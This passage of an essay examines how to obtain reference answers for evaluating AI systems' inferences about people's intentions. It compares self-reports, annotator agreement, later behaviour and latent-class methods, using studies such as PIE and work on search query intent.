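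The work classifier's instructions, which the blog post reproduces, are to judge whether the last message seems "likely to be related to doing some work/employment". The answer depends on how the message looks to a reader, and a request to improve a spreadsheet looks much the same whether it is for an employer or a local football club. The user would be an excellent source here, because people generally know whether they are being paid for what they are doing. Chatterji and colleagues point out that surveys about chatbot use may be biased, but asking a small random sample of users a one-line question during a conversation would avoid most problems of memory.

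Classifier errors do not necessarily undermine the trend. If the classifier mislabelled 10 per cent of messages in each direction throughout, an observed share of 53 per cent would correspond to a true share of 54 per cent, and an observed 70 per cent to a true 75 per cent, so the real increase would be larger than the reported one. The trend would be in doubt only if the errors had changed over time, for instance because people had begun to give less context when asking about work, and the 149 public conversations cannot rule that out.

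### An answer key made from agreement

Psychology has a much older example in the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. In the 2001 version by Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues, people look at 36 photographs of the area around someone's eyes and choose which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. For the first photograph, the choices are playful, comforting, irritated and bored, and the correct answer is "playful".

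The pictures came from magazines, so no one knows whether the man in the photograph felt playful. The test's creators chose the words themselves and accepted an answer if at least five of eight judges picked it and no more than two picked any one alternative. They then tried 40 photographs on a larger group and dropped those for which fewer than half the people chose the intended word or more than a quarter chose the same wrong one.

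These rules guarantee that most people agree with the key. Someone who rightly saw that a model was bored during a long photo shoot would lose a point. A high score shows that a person, or an AI system that can process images, interprets eyes as most people do. This could be useful in a clinic, since someone who interprets faces very differently from everyone else may have trouble in conversation. But the score measures agreement with other observers, though psychologists have often treated it as a measure of accuracy.

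Other evidence for the test's validity is also weak. In *Construct validity evidence reporting practices for the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 1,461 studies that had used the test. They looked for six kinds of evidence, such as whether scores remain stable on a retest and correlate with scores on related tests. They found none in 63 per cent of the studies, and the evidence in the rest often fell short of accepted standards. Better evidence would make the scores easier to interpret, but it would not show what the people in the photographs had felt.

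### When readers are the right judges

When the question is how other people will take a message, their agreement is the right standard. Suppose a woman writes to a former colleague, "Fine, half past nine then", and asks a chatbot whether it sounds annoyed. She already knows whether she is annoyed, so the best reference answer is the colleague's own reaction, followed by the reaction of people like him.

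Oprea and Magdy make a similar distinction. A company studying customers' opinions of its products needs to know what the customers meant, while a platform moderating hate speech also has to consider how different audiences might interpret a post. Even if an author sincerely says a remark was a joke, it could still frighten the people it was about.

Outside annotators' labels can depend on who the annotators are. Oprea and Magdy describe an earlier study in which Indian linguists relabeled tweets that Americans had judged for sarcasm. Indian and American annotators disagreed with each other more than annotators of the same nationality did. Both groups were right about how the tweets came across to them, so someone using the labels may need to know which readers found a tweet sarcastic.

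A majority vote can also hide a large minority. If four out of ten colleagues would read "Fine, half past nine then" as annoyed, the majority label is "not annoyed". A chatbot that reassures the woman then gets full marks, while one that warns her that many people would hear irritation gets none. Scoring predictions against the share of readers who react in each way would reward the warning, which is more useful to her.

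A single message can need both its author's label and the annotators' labels. In the iSarcasm test set, annotators read sarcasm into 50 tweets that their authors had labeled sincere. Telling those authors "people may think you're being sarcastic" would be good advice. Telling them "you were being sarcastic" would be wrong according to their own labels, but grading against the annotators' consensus would mark both statements correct.

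## Checking an inference against what the person did next

A pedestrian filmed from a passing car is gone before anyone can ask what she wanted, but the video shows whether she crossed the road. Checking an inference against what she did next seems more objective than asking her or polling strangers, because it doesn't depend on her memory or their stereotypes. However, people often don't do what they intend, and the same action can have several explanations.

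### Pedestrians who seemed to want to cross

In *PIE*, Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) tried to label the intentions of 1,842 pedestrians they had filmed from a car in downtown Toronto. They thought they couldn't get true labels, because that would have meant interviewing people on the street and also watching what those people did after the car had passed. Instead, they showed viewers a clip of a few seconds for each pedestrian, ending before any crossing began, and asked, "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" Five people in a laboratory watched every clip, and hundreds of online participants together gave ten more answers per clip.

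The answers were very consistent, with intraclass correlations of 0.97 in the laboratory and 0.93 online. Both figures describe a panel's average rating. If a panel of *k* raters has a correlation of *R*, the figure for one rater is

*R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*)

This gives about 0.87 for a single laboratory viewer and 0.57 for a single online viewer, so the online viewers disagreed a good deal with one another, which the averages don't show.

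| | Pedestrian crossed | Pedestrian did not cross |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers: wants to cross | 512 | 898 |
| Viewers: does not want to cross | 2 | 430 |

If a model reproduced the viewers' judgements exactly and a tester graded it against the crossings, it would be right in 942 of the 1,842 cases (512 + 430), or 51 per cent. A model that always answered "will not cross" would be right in 72 per cent.

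The viewers missed only two of the 514 people who crossed, which Rasouli and colleagues found reassuring. But so few misses don't by themselves show that the viewers were accurate, because a viewer who said yes every time would have missed nobody, and these viewers thought that 77 per cent of all the pedestrians wanted to cross.

Many of the 898 people in the top right of the table probably crossed behind the car that was filming, rather than changing their minds. Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024) explain in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* that the data set counts only crossing in front of the car as "crossing", while the viewers judged whether the person wanted to cross the street at all. If a woman waited for the car to pass and then crossed behind it, the data set records an intention to cross but no crossing. The 51 per cent therefore reflects this difference at least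 as much as mistakes by the viewers or pedestrians not doing what they intended. Rasouli and Kotseruba describe the intention labels as "not ground truth per se".

They also tested four models on both questions, and the results show why a score on one cannot replace a score on the other. PedFormer predicted crossings with 89 per cent accuracy and SFGRU with 83 per cent. But when the models had to sort pedestrians into those who wanted to cross, those who did not and unclear cases, SFGRU matched the viewers 76 per cent of the time and PedFormer 70 per cent. Answering "wants to cross" every time would have matched the viewers in 75 per cent of the test samples, so neither model did well on this question.

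Jing, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *PSI* that most pedestrian data sets mix two kinds of intention. A future-directed intention is a plan to cross the road at some point, while a present-directed one leads straight to stepping out. For their own data set, they asked 9 to 24 annotators per encounter, across 196 encounters, whether the pedestrian intended to cross in front of the car before it arrived. Annotators could change their answer at any frame. This narrower question is closer to something observable, though the answers still come from annotators rather than the pedestrians themselves.

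Jing and colleagues also point out that some data sets, such as LOKI, use a pedestrian's later action as the label for the earlier intention. By that definition, nobody can intend to cross and then wait, so all 898 people in the top right of the table would count as having had no intention to cross.

### How often people do what they intend

Psychologists call the difference between what people intend and what they do the intention-behaviour gap. The best evidence on its size comes from experiments that change people's intentions and then observe their behaviour. Webb and Sheeran's *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) pooled 47 of these experiments. On average, intentions rose by *d* = 0.66 and behaviour by *d* = 0.36, where *d* is the difference between the average scores of the treated and untreated groups, measured in standard deviations. If the scores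 follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen treated person would have a stronger intention than a randomly chosen untreated one 68 per cent of the time and do more of the behaviour 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for each if there were no effect.

Even the smaller effect may not be entirely due to intentions. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, note that 15 further experiments barely changed intentions (*d* = 0.07), yet behaviour still rose by 0.20. The treatments presumably worked partly in other ways, such as by making people more confident. Conner and Norman also cite a review of 11 experiments on physical activity that found a wider gap: intentions rose by 0.45 and behaviour by only 0.15.

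Studies that measure people's intentions without trying to change them find that intentions correlate moderately with later behaviour. The average correlation across 465 studies in Conner and Norman's review is 0.42, so differences in intention account for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) found almost the same correlation, 0.41, in 92 studies of exercise.

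Many of these studies asked people what they had done instead of observing it. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) reports on an earlier review in which intentions and people's sense of control together explained 31 per cent of the variation in self-reported behaviour but only 20 per cent in objectively measured behaviour. Someone who meant to exercise may remember exercising more than they did. A tester who checks an inference with a follow-up questionnaire is therefore using a second self-report, with many of the weaknesses of the first.

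Rhodes and de Bruijn (2013), in *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?*, divided 3,899 people from ten studies into four groups, by whether they intended to meet public health guidelines for exercise and whether they then met them. This grouping shows which way people depart from their intentions, which averages and correlations don't. Of every 100 people, about 42 intended to meet the guidelines and did, 36 intended to and did not, 21 did neither, and 2 met them without intending to. (The figures sum to 101 because of rounding.) The gap is the share of people who intended to meet the guidelines but didn't, which is 36 out of 78, or 46 per cent. A newer meta-analysis, cited in *Physical activity behavior pathway from intention to action in older adults*, found a gap of 47.6 per cent.

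A system that knew these people's intentions perfectly would be marked wrong about more than a third of them if it were graded on what they did. Nearly all of those errors would be about people who intended to exercise but didn't. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, call this group "inclined abstainers" and find that it is mainly responsible for the gap between intention and behavior in other research too.

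This makes action much better evidence than inaction. In the exercise studies, about 95 per cent of the people who met the guidelines had intended to, but so had 63 per cent of those who did not. The pedestrians show the same pattern, as far as the viewers can be trusted. Nearly everyone who crossed had seemed to want to, but so had 68 per cent of those who did not cross. A tester who sees the predicted action can therefore usually conclude that the person meant to do it, but learns much less from not seeing it.

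### Which intentions people act on

People act on strong intentions more often than on weak ones, though the difference is smaller than one might hope. Conner and Norman's 2022 review includes data on almost 1,000 adults who rated, from 1 to 7 (with 4 as neutral), how much they agreed that they intended to do the recommended amount of exercise over the next month.

| Strength of intention | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
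|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported exercising enough in all four weeks | 0% | 0% | 9% | 17% | 28% | 33% | 51% |

People with the strongest intentions still failed to act on them about half the time. A yes-or-no label would also group people who chose 5 with those who chose 7, although those who chose 7 were nearly twice as likely to follow through.

Whether an intention lasts seems to matter more. Across seven studies in the same review, intentions correlated 0.60 with behaviour when they were stable and only 0.27 when they were not. Behaviour tracks an intention better when the action comes soon afterwards, probably mainly because the person has less time to change their mind. The people in Dulany and O'Connell's card-sorting experiment, who acted on their stated plans within moments, almost never departed from them. But stable intentions can predict behaviour over much longer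 periods, and in one study they predicted healthy eating six years later. People can also fail to act on an intention after a very short delay. Sheeran and Webb cite an experiment in which 8 per cent of participants forgot to carry out an intention after just five seconds, and 24 per cent did when their attention was divided.

Only about half of the studies in one review found that people act on their intentions more reliably when they feel in control. Sheeran and Webb suggest that people tend to underestimate how hard things are, so their sense of control is a poor guide to the control they have.

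The pedestrian data show how much actual control can matter. In Rasouli and Kotseruba's test samples, viewers thought the pedestrian wanted to cross in 88 per cent of cases when the car was stationary and in 74 per cent when it was travelling faster than 30 km/h. The pedestrian then crossed in front of the car in 79 per cent of cases when it was stationary, but in only 4 per cent when it was travelling faster than 30 km/h. The two sets of samples cover slightly different moments, and a car may be stationary because people are crossing. Still, few people step in front of a fast car, even when they want to cross.

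Some people appear not to act on their intentions because the behaviour measured doesn't match the intention. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond the cross‐section* that the two should have the same target, action, context and time. For example, a researcher could ask someone each day from Monday whether she intends to go to Friday's fitness class, and then record whether she went. Asking whether she intends to "exercise regularly" over the next six months and then counting her active minutes last week compares two different things. The same applies to an AI's inferences. "She will step in front of this car in the next three seconds" is easy to test, but nobody could say which action on which day would refute "she wants to get fit".

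### One action, several explanations

A person may do what a system predicted, but for a different reason. Rasouli and colleagues give the example of someone at a bus stop who steps into the road to see whether the bus is coming. Software that tracks movement could take this for the start of a crossing. A longer video would settle that case, because the person would step back onto the pavement. Separating what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it is much harder.

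Suppose a commuter can take the 8:15 or the 8:45 and takes the 8:45 on eight mornings out of ten. Let *D* be how much more he values the 8:45 than the 8:15, and let β be how reliably he chooses what he values. In the model of choice that Morris and colleagues used for imaginary homes, his probability of taking the 8:45 is

1 / (1 + e^(−β*D*))

This equals 0.8 whenever β × *D* is about 1.39. His behaviour fixes the product but neither of the two numbers.

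| Explanation | *D* | β | Takes the 8:45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He slightly prefers the 8:45 and chooses carefully | 0.69 | 2 | 80% |
| He strongly prefers the 8:45 and chooses carelessly | 1.39 | 1 | 80% |
| He prefers the 8:15 but usually sleeps through his alarm | −1.39 | −1 | 80% |

Observing him for another thousand mornings would make the 80 per cent figure more certain but wouldn't favour any of the three explanations, because all three would get the same score for predicting tomorrow's train. But an assistant that accepted either of the first two would reserve him a seat on the 8:45, while one that accepted the third would offer him a louder alarm.

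Changing his circumstances could help distinguish the explanations. Suppose his employer offers him a bonus, worth 1 on the same scale as *D*, for taking the 8:15. The first explanation then predicts that he will take the 8:45 on 35 per cent of mornings, the second 60 per cent and the third 92 per cent. The experiment separates them only because we assume that he wants the bonus, that we know how much it is worth to him and that β stays the same. Without the first assumption, he might take the 8:15 more often because he dislikes money and is bad at avoiding what he dislikes.

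Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that behaviour alone cannot rule out any set of preferences, however absurd it seems. They treat a person's behaviour as the product of a set of preferences and a planner, which is whatever turns preferences into actions, errors included. For any behaviour and any set of preferences, some planner would produce that behaviour from those preferences. This would be true even if we knew what the person would do in every possible situation.

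Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either, because some very strange explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. In one, the commuter is perfectly rational and wants to do everything he does, including sleeping through his alarm. In another, he is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite. In a third, he wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. The sensible explanation, that he has ordinary wants and makes ordinary mistakes, is probably more complicated than any of these because it has to describe both the wants and the mistakes.

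Their result means that we can still learn what people want, but only by making some assumptions about them that their behaviour cannot confirm. Morris and colleagues could use choices to check self-reports because they assumed that people tend to choose the homes they value more. Dennett's account of belief and desire starts from a similar assumption, that people are broadly rational. This is reasonable when someone chooses between two flats on a screen, but much less so for a smoker who has tried to quit four times. A system that infers her wishes from her purchases will conclude that she wants to smoke.

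### When a question or an AI's help changes the outcome

Asking people what they intend may change what they do. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which 26 per cent of students who were asked about their intentions to exercise reported exercising two months later, compared with 14 per cent of students who weren't asked. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. One of its older names, "self-erasing errors of prediction", describes the problem for a grader. A student who would not otherwise have exercised may do so because she said she would, and her prediction will then be graded as correct.

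In most evaluations, asking people about their intentions is unlikely to change their later behaviour much. Wood and colleagues pooled 116 tests and found an average effect of *d* = 0.24, which fell to 0.15 after a correction for unpublished results. Questions that asked people to predict their behaviour had an effect of 0.29, while questions about intentions had an effect of 0.12, which was not statistically significant. In *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020), the average across 43 health trials with more than 100,000 participants was 0.06. The six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance showed no average effect (−0.02), while the others averaged 0.09. Registration makes it harder to report only favourable results, so those six deserve extra weight, although their results varied a good deal. A tester can check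 for an effect by leaving a random group unasked.

An AI system that acts on its inference can have a much larger effect. Suppose a chatbot infers that 100 users would like to travel earlier and suggests an earlier train to each of them, and 60 take it. Suppose it also makes the same inference about 100 similar users but suggests nothing to them, and only 30 travel earlier. Then half of the 60 apparent successes came from the suggestion.

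The 30 per cent is not the true accuracy either, because some of the other 70 may have wanted to travel earlier without knowing there was a suitable train. The comparison group shows only what people do without help, so the tester would still have to ask them what they wanted.

Acting on an inference can also make a correct one look wrong. If a chatbot infers that a user is about to miss a deadline and reminds him, he may meet it. If a car's software infers that a pedestrian is about to step out and brakes, she may wait because the sudden stop startled her. If she had been planning to wait, she might have crossed because the car stopped, which would have made a wrong inference look right.

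Developers can't safely disable braking for a random half of pedestrians. They can test the software on recordings from cars driven by humans, as researchers do with PIE, so that its inferences don't affect the outcome. But human drivers also slow down for people who look as if they might cross, so these recordings don't show what pedestrians would have done if nobody had reacted to them.

### When buying counts as wanting to buy

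Studies of online shopping largely treat a purchase as if it were the intention to buy. *From Explicit Elements to Implicit Intent* (Liu, 2026) describes software that infers "purchase intent" from visits to a shop's website. The software uses a public data set called Online Shoppers Purchasing Intention, which covers 12,330 visits and includes details such as how many product pages the visitor opened. The data set's label is a column called "Revenue", which shows whether the visit ended in a purchase, as about 15 per cent did. Liu calls this column the "ground-truth indicator", but the data set has no record of what any visitor intended.

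Parts of Liu's software distinguish buying from wanting to buy. One rule gives some credit to visits with a lot of browsing and no measured commercial value, because these may contain "latent conversion intent". Another checks for signs that a purchase came from promotional pressure rather than a real preference. But the label reflects neither distinction. If a woman spends an hour comparing boots and buys a pair on her phone the next day, her first visit is labeled as having no intent.

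Grading inferences about intent by what people did next can change a score substantially. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 visitors want to buy something, and that 150 of them do so before they leave. A system that identifies all 300 correctly gets 850 cases right when graded on purchases, because the 150 of them who left without buying count as mistakes. A system that answers "no intent" for everyone also gets 850 right, because it is marked wrong only on the 150 who bought something.

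A shop that wants to forecast sales needs exactly this label, and could call the task purchase prediction. The name matters if the shop reads the score as a measure of how well its software infers what customers want. Training the software to raise that score would make it ignore the 150 people who wanted something and left without it, perhaps because their size was out of stock, even though theirs are the intentions the shop would gain most from knowing.

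### What later behaviour can confirm

Behaviour is the right reference answer when the system's job is to predict behaviour. A car has to avoid people who step in front of it, whatever their reasons, so for that purpose the 514 recorded crossings in PIE are better labels than the viewers' opinions. The test is fair if the system makes a specific prediction before the event, the prediction doesn't influence the outcome, and the system scores higher than it would by always giving the most common answer. Passing would justify saying that the software predicts crossings, but not that it identifies which pedestrians want to cross, since the best predictor of crossings would correctly answer "no" for someone waiting impatiently for the car to pass.

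A tester who wants to draw conclusions about intentions can learn more from inaction by recording whether the person had a chance to act. If a woman stays at the kerb while cars stream past, the tester can infer almost nothing about what she wants. If the road is clear for twenty seconds and she still doesn't cross, she is probably waiting for a bus.

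## Studies that use several reference answers for the same case

A tester who doubts every kind of reference answer can collect several kinds for the same cases and see where they differ. Search engines make this fairly easy because they log what people click on and can show users a question on the results page.

### One set of search queries, labelled three ways

*Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries* (Lewandowski, Drechsler and von Mach, 2012) used three sources of evidence about what people wanted when they searched T-Online, a large German search portal. First, crowd workers labelled 49,919 queries, with two workers judging whether each searcher wanted a particular website, wanted to do something online such as booking a flight, was likely to spend money, or wanted something local. The second source was 19 months of click records for the 24,807 queries with at least 100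 clicks. For the third, the researchers put a survey link on the results page whenever someone typed one of the queries, and 549 searchers said what they were looking for.

Only 11 per cent of these 549 queries got exactly the same labels from the searcher and the crowd.

| What the searcher wanted | Searchers who said so | Queries where at least one crowd worker said so | Searcher and crowd matched | Match expected by chance |
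|---|---|---|---|---|
| A particular website | 35% | 80% | 45% | 41% |
| An online transaction | 78% | 65% | 62% | 58% |
| Something commercial | 31% | 45% | 60% | 52% |
| Something local | 7% | 9% | 85% | 85% |

The last column follows from the first two if a label counts whenever at least one worker said "yes". On that assumption, Cohen's kappa is below 0.2 for all four labels. Agreement on local queries reaches 85 per cent only because each side said "no" to more than nine queries in ten. Verberne and colleagues found similarly poor agreement between searchers and assessors.

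Some of the disagreement comes from how the forms were designed. The survey counted people as wanting a transaction if they were looking for a site where they could continue their search, while the crowd's instructions required some activity beyond collecting information. Searchers could call a query local only if they had first said they wanted a product or service.

Some of the searchers' answers were also hard to believe, such as saying they had no particular website in mind after typing a web address. Lewandowski and colleagues looked for contradictions of this kind and judged only 260 of the 549 answers plausible. Among those 260, 56 per cent of searchers wanted a particular website, much closer to the crowd's 63 per cent. But this closer agreement is partly circular, because the survey was supposed to test outsiders' judgements and the filter removed searchers whose answers clashed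 with how their queries looked to an outsider.

The click records seem to do better. Among queries where at least 90 per cent of the clicks went to the first result, both crowd workers had said that the searcher wanted a particular website for 81 per cent, and neither had said so for 5 per cent. Clicks on advertisements were a weaker sign of commercial intent. But both tests used the crowd's labels as the standard, and the paper concludes that those labels are unreliable. Click records also combine the clicks of everyone who typed the same query. When several survey participants had typed the same query, they usually gave it different labels, so even the best single label would have been wrong for some of them.

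Lewandowski and colleagues found neither the crowd nor the survey satisfactory. They recommend expert judges, clearer instructions and a probability for each possible intent. The last is probably the most useful, because an expert knows no more than a crowd worker about the person who typed the query. Users' behaviour can help to list the possible intents. *Inferring Query Intent from Reformulations and Clicks* (Radlinski, Szummer and Craswell, 2010) uses clicks and reworded searches to find the popular meanings of a query, and reports that the resulting lists were more complete and closer to users' own intents than those of expert judges.

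### Suicidal intent

Mislabelling suicidal intent can do much more harm than mislabelling a search query. Self-reports, clinicians' judgements and outcomes are all available as reference answers, but each is unreliable for a different reason.

*Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide* (Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs, 2003) reviewed the records of 76 patients who died by suicide in hospital or just after discharge. For 50 of them, the notes recorded the patient's last statement about suicidal thoughts, and 78 per cent of these 50 had denied having any. Some presumably concealed their intention, but others may have told the truth and felt differently later, since the notes show that patients' symptoms often eased and returned within the final week.

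The 78 per cent does not show how denying suicidal thoughts relates to the risk of suicide, because the study had no comparison group. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 patients die by suicide and that 8 of the 10 had denied suicidal thoughts. If 9,000 of the survivors had also denied them, the death rate is about 9 per 10,000 among patients who denied such thoughts and 20 per 10,000 among those who reported them. If only 6,000 of the survivors had denied them, the rates are about 13 and 5, and denial would go with a higher risk. Busch and colleagues conclude, more narrowly, that a denial alone is not a reliable basis for judging risk.

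Signs that staff can observe have the same problem. Busch and colleagues found severe anxiety or agitation recorded in the notes from the last week of life for 79 per cent of the 76 patients. Practitioners had also recorded anxiety or agitation for most of the 157 patients who died by suicide in Berman's *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment*. These figures suggest what clinicians should look for, but a study of people who died cannot show how many equally anxious patients survived.

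Clinicians reading a chatbot conversation usually have less information than hospital staff. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses in serious mental health situations and agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time. They judged whether the response was desirable, not whether the user was suicidal. That is a sensible question, because a good response to a worrying message may be the same whatever the user intends. But their agreement doesn't show how accurately anyone can detect intent. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how many responses were good. Agreement of 71 to 77 per cent gives a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if half the responses were good, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if four-fifths were.

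Suicidal intent is also rare among users, so even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Suppose that 150 of 100,000 users have such an intent, and that a detector finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly. Overall accuracy is useless for judging such a detector, because one that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99.85 per cent of users. The rarity of intent also makes OpenAI's estimate sensitive to small errors. If the method behind it wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, about 100 of every 150 users it flagged would be mistakes.

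Waiting to see whether a patient dies does not show whether an inference was correct, because people who recognise the risk try to prevent the death. In Busch and colleagues' study, 23 of the 45 patients whose precautions were on record were with staff or under checks about every 15 minutes. Staff had evidently recognised a risk in these patients, and the study does not include any patients whom such precautions saved. If death were the reference answer, a correct inference that led to effective help would count as a false alarm. Testers could not withhold help from a random group to find out what would have happened without it.

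Test writers can avoid these problems by writing the intent into a conversation themselves, but they then have to guess how someone hiding that intent would write. According to a later update from OpenAI, signals of risk can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. A developer could have clinicians judge whether a conversation contains warning signs, use confidential questionnaires to learn what people report, and track people's outcomes and the help they received. These would be three separate measurements, and doing well on the first would not show that a system does well on the others.

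### Comparing methods across several traits

When sources disagree, a tester needs to tell how much of each one reflects the person and how much reflects the method. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and comparing all the correlations.

Suppose passengers writing to a travel assistant rate how rushed and how worried they feel, and annotators rate the same two things from the messages. The numbers are invented, and those in brackets are reliabilities.

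| | Passenger: rushed | Passenger: worried | Annotators: rushed | Annotators: worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger: rushed | (0.85) | | | |
| Passenger: worried | 0.25 | (0.80) | | |
| Annotators: rushed | 0.40 | 0.20 | (0.90) | |
| Annotators: worried | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.75 | (0.88) |

The two methods should agree on the same trait, and they do to some extent, with correlations of 0.40 for being rushed and 0.35 for being worried. These figures should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, and they are (0.20 and 0.22). Campbell and Fiske then ask whether two methods agree on one trait more than a single method agrees with itself across traits. The passengers' ratings pass, because 0.40 and 0.35 are both above 0.25. The annotators' ratings fail badly. Their scores for "rushed" and "worried" correlate 0.75, so they may be reacting to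 one thing, such as a curt tone, and recording it twice. Someone who saw only their reliabilities of about 0.9 would think that these were excellent labels. (A further condition, that the traits relate to one another in the same pattern under every method, needs at least three traits.)

Campbell and Fiske compared scores from a 1936 study of a "social intelligence" test. Scores on the part that measured how well people recognised mental states correlated 0.23 and 0.31 with two other parts, but 0.47 with an ordinary vocabulary test. The same comparison could be useful for theory-of-mind tests for language models, since a model may do well on them mainly because it is good at reading.

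Campbell and Fiske also compared 124 trainee psychologists' ratings of themselves with ratings by three teammates who had lived with them for six days. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.46 for being assertive and 0.43 for being talkative, but at 0.02 for being cool and aloof and −0.07 for being self-centred. Teammates can hear how much someone talks, but whether a quiet person is aloof or shy depends more on what that person is thinking. People may also be reluctant to call themselves self-centred.

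The original method relies on inspecting raw correlations, which mix real differences with measurement error. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the statistical models meant to replace it often fail to produce usable estimates, even on data simulated to suit them, and that experts disagree about which to use. They recommend measuring each trait with several questions, correcting for error, and then testing the original conditions formally. Even a corrected matrix cannot show which of two methods is right when they disagree. It also overstates validity if the two methods share a source of error.

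### Estimating error rates without a perfect standard

Latent-class models treat the true answer as hidden, or "latent", and also estimate how often each source is wrong. The best-known version comes from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), which aimed to estimate the errors of people compiling medical records. In one of its examples, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. The procedure starts with a guess at each patient's true rating, such as the majority's choice, and estimates each anaesthetist's error rates as though the guess were correct. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to anaesthetists who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

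The information comes from the pattern of agreement. Suppose three sources each answer the same yes-or-no question, err equally often in both directions, and make their mistakes independently. If the first two are right with probabilities *a*₁ and *a*₂, they agree with probability *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

*m*₁₂ = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1)

The other two pairs give *m*₁₃ and *m*₂₃ in the same way, and therefore

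2*a*₁ − 1 = √(*m*₁₂*m*₁₃ / *m*₂₃)

Suppose users' self-reports agree with annotators 74 per cent of the time and with a language model 66 per cent of the time, while the annotators and the model agree 62 per cent of the time. The three values of *m* are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula and its counterparts then give accuracies of 90 per cent for the self-reports, 80 per cent for the annotators and 70 per cent for the model, without anyone needing to know the true answer in any case.

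With three sources that may err more often in one direction than the other, there are seven unknowns: two error rates for each source and the share of true "yes" cases. Three sources give just enough information to estimate these, but two sources don't give enough to estimate their five. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two are enough if a tester uses them in two groups that have different shares of "yes" cases, and each source's error rates are the same in both groups. They applied this to two tuberculosis tests, using data from a school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 per cent of infections, close to the 3.0 and 3.3 per cent found in an earlier study of patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis.

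### When the sources share a theory of behaviour

These estimates depend on the sources making their mistakes independently. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable when two tests have "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, although both tests in their own example were skin tests. Annotators and language models have closely related bases, since they read the same messages and share expectations about what people usually mean.

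For example, the annotators and the model might share enough mistakes to agree 80 per cent of the time instead of 62, with the accuracies still at 90, 80 and 70 per cent. The users' mistakes are still independent of theirs, so the other two agreement rates do not change.

| Source | True accuracy | Estimate if mistakes are independent | Estimate if annotators and model share mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
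| Users' self-reports | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Annotators | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| Language model | 70% | 70% | 82% |

When two sources are often wrong together, the most accurate source can look like the worst because it disagrees with them. Walter and Irwig (1988) warn of this in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. In their example, three readers checked 1,692 chest X-rays from asbestos workers. One reader seemed less accurate than the other two, but the results would also fit two readers who tended to make the same mistakes. With only three sources, the data can't test the model's assumption that the sources make errors independently. Four or more sources allow a test, but Walter and Irwig caution that it may easily miss a problem and that a bad fit can have other causes.

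*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models was worth only about two independent judges. Choosing models from different families did not restore independence, and the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different families. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, Dawid and Skene's method got 70.7 per cent of the answers right, compared with 72.0 per cent for a simple majority vote. On another test, it did slightly better than the majority vote. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that models share training data as well as model families, so their errors may be related in ways that the classical methods do not allow for.

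A person's own explanation can share outsiders' errors if, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, it rests on the same theories of behaviour that outsiders use. Suppose 30 of 100 users opened a chatbot instead of a timetable only because its window was already on the screen. If these 30 users, the annotators and a language model all give saving time as the reason, the three sources agree perfectly. A latent-class model would then estimate an error rate of zero for each source, although all three are wrong about 30 users.

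*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* argues that the similarity between participants' and observers' reports is also poor evidence that people lack insight. Both groups may be right. To find out whether they are, a tester needs evidence that does not come from anybody's theory of behaviour, such as an experiment that leaves the window open for a random half of users.

Self-reports are more independent when they concern a current goal. A user who says "I need to reach Leeds by ten" is using knowledge that the annotators and the model lack. She could still lie, but her lie would not usually match their mistakes unless she chose the most ordinary cover story.

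### An evaluation plan for a travel assistant

Suppose a rail company wants to know how well its assistant infers users' goals. The company should first define the target narrowly, such as what the user was trying to get done when they sent their first message. Suitable answers would include arriving by a certain time, changing a ticket and claiming a refund. The reason someone has to arrive by ten is outside this target, so the results could not show that the assistant understands users' motives.

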